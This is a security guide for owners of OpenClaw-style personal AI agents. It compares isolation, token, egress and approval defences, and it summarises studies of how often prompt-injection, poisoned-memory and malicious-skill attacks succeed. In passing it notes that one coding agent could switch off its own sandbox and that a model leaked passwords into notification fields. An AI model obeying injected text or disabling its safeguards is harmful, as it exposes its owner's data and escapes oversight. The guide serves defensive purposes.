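| An intruder at the provider | A local model for the most sensitive text. Cost: a weaker model that is easier to steer. | Accounts made for the agent, with short-lived tokens. Cost: the owner has to set them up and renew them. | Disconnecting accounts after use. Cost: reconnecting them next time. |

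In the networked column, the provider may be the company that runs the model or the one that rents out the server. The web page in the top row poses little threat to a hosted agent with no link to the user's computer.

### Authentication, origin checks and attempt limits

A gateway that requires a long random token refuses every caller without it, including web pages and programs on the same machine. An origin check helps but can't replace the token. After AutoJack, Microsoft advised developers to require a login on every route into a local service, including routes they add later.

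ClawJacked showed that a limit on wrong guesses has to cover connections from the same machine too. The limit adds little protection if the gateway uses a random token, however, and if all local connections are counted together, a malicious page could deliberately use up the attempts and lock the owner out for a few minutes.

These measures only check who is connecting. They don't help when the owner gives the agent a malicious document, and malware that can read the owner's files can copy the token.

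### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

Isolation limits the damage a successful attack can do. The simplest form is running the agent under a second user account on the same computer, without access to the owner's documents or saved logins. The agent can still reach localhost and probably the home network.

A container gives a program its own files and network settings but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it harder to escape from, but it needs more memory and upkeep. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from a Singapore government agency, recommends combining either one with logs and limits on outgoing traffic.

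OpenClaw's standard container has no network access. According to OpenClaw, commands in the container also run without administrator rights, and the program blocks requests to run individual commands outside it. Cursor's agent, by contrast, could switch off its own sandbox. OpenClaw's owners can connect folders to the container, but the program blocks certain credential and system folders, and no setting turns this off. What the agent can reach still depends on which other tools the owner has enabled.

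Isolation does not protect data that the owner gives the agent access to. An agent in a perfect virtual machine can still read and forward the owner's mail if it has a token for the mailbox.

### Outgoing connections and access tokens

A list of approved destinations can stop a hijacked agent from contacting an attacker's server. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes how NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra restrictions, intercepts any request to an address that isn't on its list and lets the operator decide whether to allow it.

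The default list includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone, including an attacker, can have an account. In January, files left Claude Cowork through the same kind of gap, an approved connection to Anthropic's own service.

IMDA therefore prefers a proxy that can inspect each request. The agent can also send a request with a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key from a separate store. Anthropic keeps tokens out of its cloud sandboxes in a similar way, but few people would build such a proxy at home.

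Narrow, short-lived tokens are easier to manage. A thief who copies a calendar token gets only the calendar. OpenClaw's cloud workers, temporary machines for coding tasks, receive credentials that last ten minutes. At Salesloft, the main theft of data came at least five weeks after the theft of the tokens. Tokens that expired within a day would have been useless by then, unless the thieves could also renew them.

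An expiry date doesn't prevent misuse while the token is valid, though, and some services don't offer tokens with narrow permissions.

### Private tunnels, separate gateways and logs

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* advises owners to use an encrypted tunnel instead of opening a port on their router. The gateway can then stay on localhost, and only devices with the right key can connect.

Tailscale can provide such a tunnel, but OpenClaw can use it in two modes that are easy to confuse. According to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*, Serve keeps the dashboard within the owner's private network, while Funnel puts it on the public internet behind a shared password. Both are off by default. Even a private tunnel doesn't protect the agent from a stolen phone or an infected laptop already on the network.

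According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent can use its tools through it. It recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts. Someone then has to update each gateway.

Logs don't block an attack, but without them an owner may never learn that data was stolen. IMDA warns that OpenClaw by default saves its logs in a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart. Owners should keep logs somewhere permanent where the agent can't alter them, and keep them private because they can contain passwords.

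### Microsoft's advice and OpenClaw's trust boundary

For companies that insist on trying OpenClaw, Microsoft sets out a minimum:

- Run it in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work.
- Give it accounts, tokens and data that exist only for the agent, and no sensitive data.
- Review its saved instructions and memory regularly for changes nobody asked for.
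- Back it up, reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it at once if it behaves oddly.

A backup of the working folder alone leaves out the credentials. A backup of OpenClaw's whole folder is easier to restore but more useful to a thief. Restoring either kind could bring back a poisoned memory if the owner made the backup after the attack. Microsoft says the right decision for most organisations may be not to install OpenClaw.

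OpenClaw's documentation used to assume a single trusted operator for each gateway, and now also allows a team whose members trust each other. It describes approval requests as guardrails and recommends sandboxes and separate machines for owners who need a strong boundary. An approval covers a particular command, but if that command runs a script, the gateway can't predict everything the script will do.

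Microsoft and OpenClaw therefore agree about what isolation is for but disagree about whether it should be the default. Microsoft wants every installation isolated because it assumes that attackers will eventually get through. OpenClaw's default is designed for a trusted owner, but when that owner asks about emails or web pages, the agent reads text written by other people.

### How well defences worked in tests

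Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of these defences in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran a set of 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant built for security), with five models each.

In many of the tasks, the researchers planted marked passwords and keys in the agent's files and checked whether the markers appeared in its replies, messages, memory or logs. In others, they tested whether a planted instruction survived a restart, or whether the agent obeyed a malicious document instead of its user.

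| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average attack success | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

More than 90% of SeClaw's improvement came from its results with the two GPT models. With Opus 4.6, about one attack in five succeeded whichever program the model ran in. An OpenClaw owner using GPT-5.4 could have cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds by changing either the program or the model, but changing both would have added almost nothing.

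NemoClaw performed only slightly better than OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues conclude that the difference was small because NemoClaw's main addition, running the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, contributes little. The test may understate the benefit of NemoClaw's limits on outgoing connections, because it counted secrets that appeared in replies and logs and used simulated Google services.

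The researchers also measured how much each of SeClaw's defences reduced the attacks it was meant to stop.

| Defence | Attacks it should stop | Fall in success rate compared with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the content of skills | Harmful code in skills | 66 points |
| Restricting what skills may do | Harmful written instructions in skills | 28 points |
| Keeping tasks separate | Leaks between tasks or agents | 14 points |
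| Checking output for secrets | Leaked passwords and keys | 12 points |
| Authorising actions | Malicious documents | 9 points |
| Filtering input | Some malicious documents | 6 points |
| Checking memory | Planted memories | 1 point |

The top figure is misleading because SeClaw achieved it mostly by not loading plugins that come bundled with skills. These plugins run inside the gateway, where the model can't refuse them. Attacks through them always succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw and never on SeClaw. Removing the feature worked far better than inspecting content did elsewhere, but SeClaw's users can't use those plugins.

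A defence can also make attacks more likely to succeed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks using malicious documents succeeded in 58% of tasks on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. According to Niu and colleagues, SeClaw made the model fill in fixed fields when sending a notification, and the model entered passwords there that it had left out of ordinary text. The team tested an OpenClaw version from March 2026, so its figures don't measure OpenClaw 2.0.

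A smaller study, *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), tested a layer that stops risky tool calls before they run. It used 47 attacks on OpenClaw with six models. Without the layer, the share of attacks blocked ranged from 17% with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The layer compared each call with a list of risky patterns, blocked the worst and held others for a person's approval. This raised the share of attacks blocked to between 19% and 92%, depending on the model. GPT 5.3 Codex improved most, from 49% to 66%, while DeepSeek blocked only one more attack. No real people reviewed the held calls, so the results show how many attacks would be blocked if a person rejected every one.

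Shan and colleagues also found that OpenClaw blocked only 17% of attempts to read files outside its working folder. They recommend using a container or virtual machine instead. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) mistakenly gives this figure as the average for all 47 attacks. The six models' average without the layer was about 45%.

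In Zheng and colleagues' poisoned-memory experiment on a live OpenClaw installation, malicious add-ons succeeded 63.8% of the time even against the strongest defence tested.

### Do people read approval requests?

Users rarely refuse an agent's request to act, at least in coding tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands or use tools. They are more critical of larger decisions and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate is not a problem in itself, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested what happens when a command is harmful.

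In one study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task without being told what the study was measuring. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Human reviewers caught only six that the check had allowed, so also asking a person to approve every command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

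Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own files than with a test project. A full comparison would also have to count the harmless commands that the check blocks. Still, the gap is large enough that these reservations probably don't reverse the result.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

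- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. It passed on all seven, but people then approved almost half of them, so the group blocked 53.9%.
- A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked about 40%.

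The rules did worst because people rarely made a firm decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The software blocked the action whenever someone had chosen "never".

Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding that call, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 68% of the rest. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of only 18 actions and had no real money or data at stake.

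Developers often see approval requests that are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 users' reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request told the user too little, for example by showing an ordinary command to run a script without saying what the script would do. Because the study examined only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how common either problem is.

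Even people who aren't fatigued can approve harmful actions. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that they are vulnerable to deception passed on by an agent, partly because they misunderstand how agents work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a careful person can also approve a series of steps that are each harmless but add up to something they had forbidden. Someone might let an agent save a salary list in a folder and later let it share that folder with a client.

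Permission requests would be more useful if there were fewer of them and each stated the consequence of the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user can undo an action. After one interviewee in that study refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal.

Automatic checks can also help against malicious documents. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test this, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 6% succeeded with automatic review. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's automatic check and none succeeded with it, so most of the protection probably came from the models themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes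 themselves.

### A laptop assistant with email and files

Someone who runs OpenClaw on an everyday laptop to search their mail, sort files and draft replies needs a gateway on localhost with a random token, which takes almost no effort. The larger danger is a malicious email, and the owner has to change the defaults to limit that danger.

The essential changes are to run the agent in a sandbox that contains only the folders it needs and, if the mail service offers one, to give it a token that can read mail but not send or delete it. The agent should also have no web access while it works with mail, because that would give it a way to send data out, the last of Willison's three conditions.

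A separate user account is optional once the sandbox works, because both protect the same files. Approval before sending mail is also optional if the agent cannot send any.

The owner should also install few skills, even if they have passed a scan. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions in which three scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills marked as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner.

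Moving the agent to a spare computer or a hosted service would protect the laptop's other files but do little to protect the mail, which the agent could read from anywhere. Someone who wants help only with mail is probably better off with a hosted agent that has read-only access to it than with an unsandboxed agent on the laptop.

### A home machine reached from a phone

An owner who wants to give the agent instructions while out can often use a messaging app, which needs no open port. The messaging account then controls the agent, so it is essential to protect the account with a second login step and to approve no other senders.

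The owner also needs a private tunnel to use the full dashboard from the phone. They should lock the phone's screen and know how to remove the phone from the private network if they lose it. A login proxy of the kind companies use is optional for one person, since the tunnel already keeps strangers out.

OpenClaw advises owners to change one setting at a time, then check that their own device can connect and an unapproved one can't. If the gateway has been open by mistake, the owner should close the port, replace the gateway's token and the credentials for connected services, and review the logs.

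A rented server would be easier for the owner to reach, but also easier for everyone else unless it stays behind the same tunnel. A cheap home computer that runs only the agent is usually the better choice. It keeps the agent away from the owner's main files and stays behind the router, although a hijacked agent might still reach other devices in the house.

### An agent shared by a team on a server

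A team might add OpenClaw to a Slack channel to answer questions about its projects. IMDA warns that the agent may then accept instructions from anybody in the channel. This deployment needs the most work:

- Everyone should sign in through the organisation's own login system, with no direct route around it.
- The agent should use accounts made for it, never an employee's own mailbox.
- In the shared channel it should have few tools. OpenClaw's suggested starting point for exposed agents allows messaging tools and blocks commands entirely.
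- Software should require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to customers. An instruction to the model isn't enough.
- Logs should go to another machine, so that the team can work out who asked for what.

IMDA also recommends testing these controls by trying to break the rules. For example, someone could ask the agent to clean up a folder, check that it waits for approval before deleting anything, and then deny approval.

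Team members who all have access to the same files can share a gateway. Members need separate gateways if the team includes outside contractors, or if some of them handle personnel records that the others may not see.

Of the four cases, this one would probably benefit most from moving to a hosted service. A service built for organisations can give each user separate permissions, and the provider has staff to maintain it. However, the team would have to accept the risk of a breach at the provider.

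VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes an option in between, Moltworker, which runs OpenClaw in a temporary virtual machine on Cloudflare's servers and requires a login on every route to the control panel. The machine disappears when a task ends, but the agent's stored data survives, and a poisoned memory presumably would too.

### A hosted agent with connected accounts

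Someone using a hosted agent has to rely on the provider to set up its origin checks, sandbox and limits on outgoing traffic. The essential safeguards left to the user are a strong login, as few connected accounts as possible, read-only access where the service offers it, and disconnecting accounts they no longer use. They should also keep approval turned on for sending, paying and deleting. They are more likely to read approval requests if there are few of them.

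Giving the agent its own mailbox and forwarding selected messages to it is optional. This is a chore, but it could be worth it for someone whose main mailbox holds medical letters or clients' secrets. Turning off stored memory is also optional. It makes the agent less convenient, but a thief finds less to read and a malicious document can't store lasting instructions in the agent's memory.

Moving the agent to the user's own machine would replace the risk of a breach at the provider with the risk of malware at home, and the user would have to install every update. This makes sense for someone who will keep a dedicated machine up to date and use a sandbox. Most other people would probably reduce their risk more by disconnecting two of their five accounts from the agent.

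### Does strict isolation defeat the purpose?

Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* argues that people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. An owner can fairly object that such an agent is hardly a personal assistant, since it couldn't search the real mailbox for the receipt for the father's iPad.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured separately. IMDA accepts that owners have to trade some safety for helpfulness.

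One reply is that an agent seldom needs all its abilities for the same job. IMDA suggests using several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for coding. In the iPad example, an agent that can read mail but not send it could find the receipt and send the answer to the owner over Telegram. The owner could then forward it to the brother, which would take a few extra seconds. A malicious email could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't send any email. The chat app would also have to avoid loading external images from the agent's reply.

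The dedicated accounts that Microsoft recommends can also hold some of the owner's data. The owner could forward travel bookings to the agent's mailbox, for example, and let it manage trips without access to the rest of their mail.

Automatic checks let an agent keep broad access with fewer interruptions. But Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test, so it is better suited to work the owner can undo than to payments or changes to the only copy of a file.

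None of these safeguards satisfies an owner who wants one agent to read everything, browse anywhere and send messages without asking, because that agent can't be well isolated and still do its job. IMDA advises anyone who takes this risk to do so deliberately, not because they overlooked the default settings. Such an owner can still keep sensitive files, such as tax returns, on another computer.
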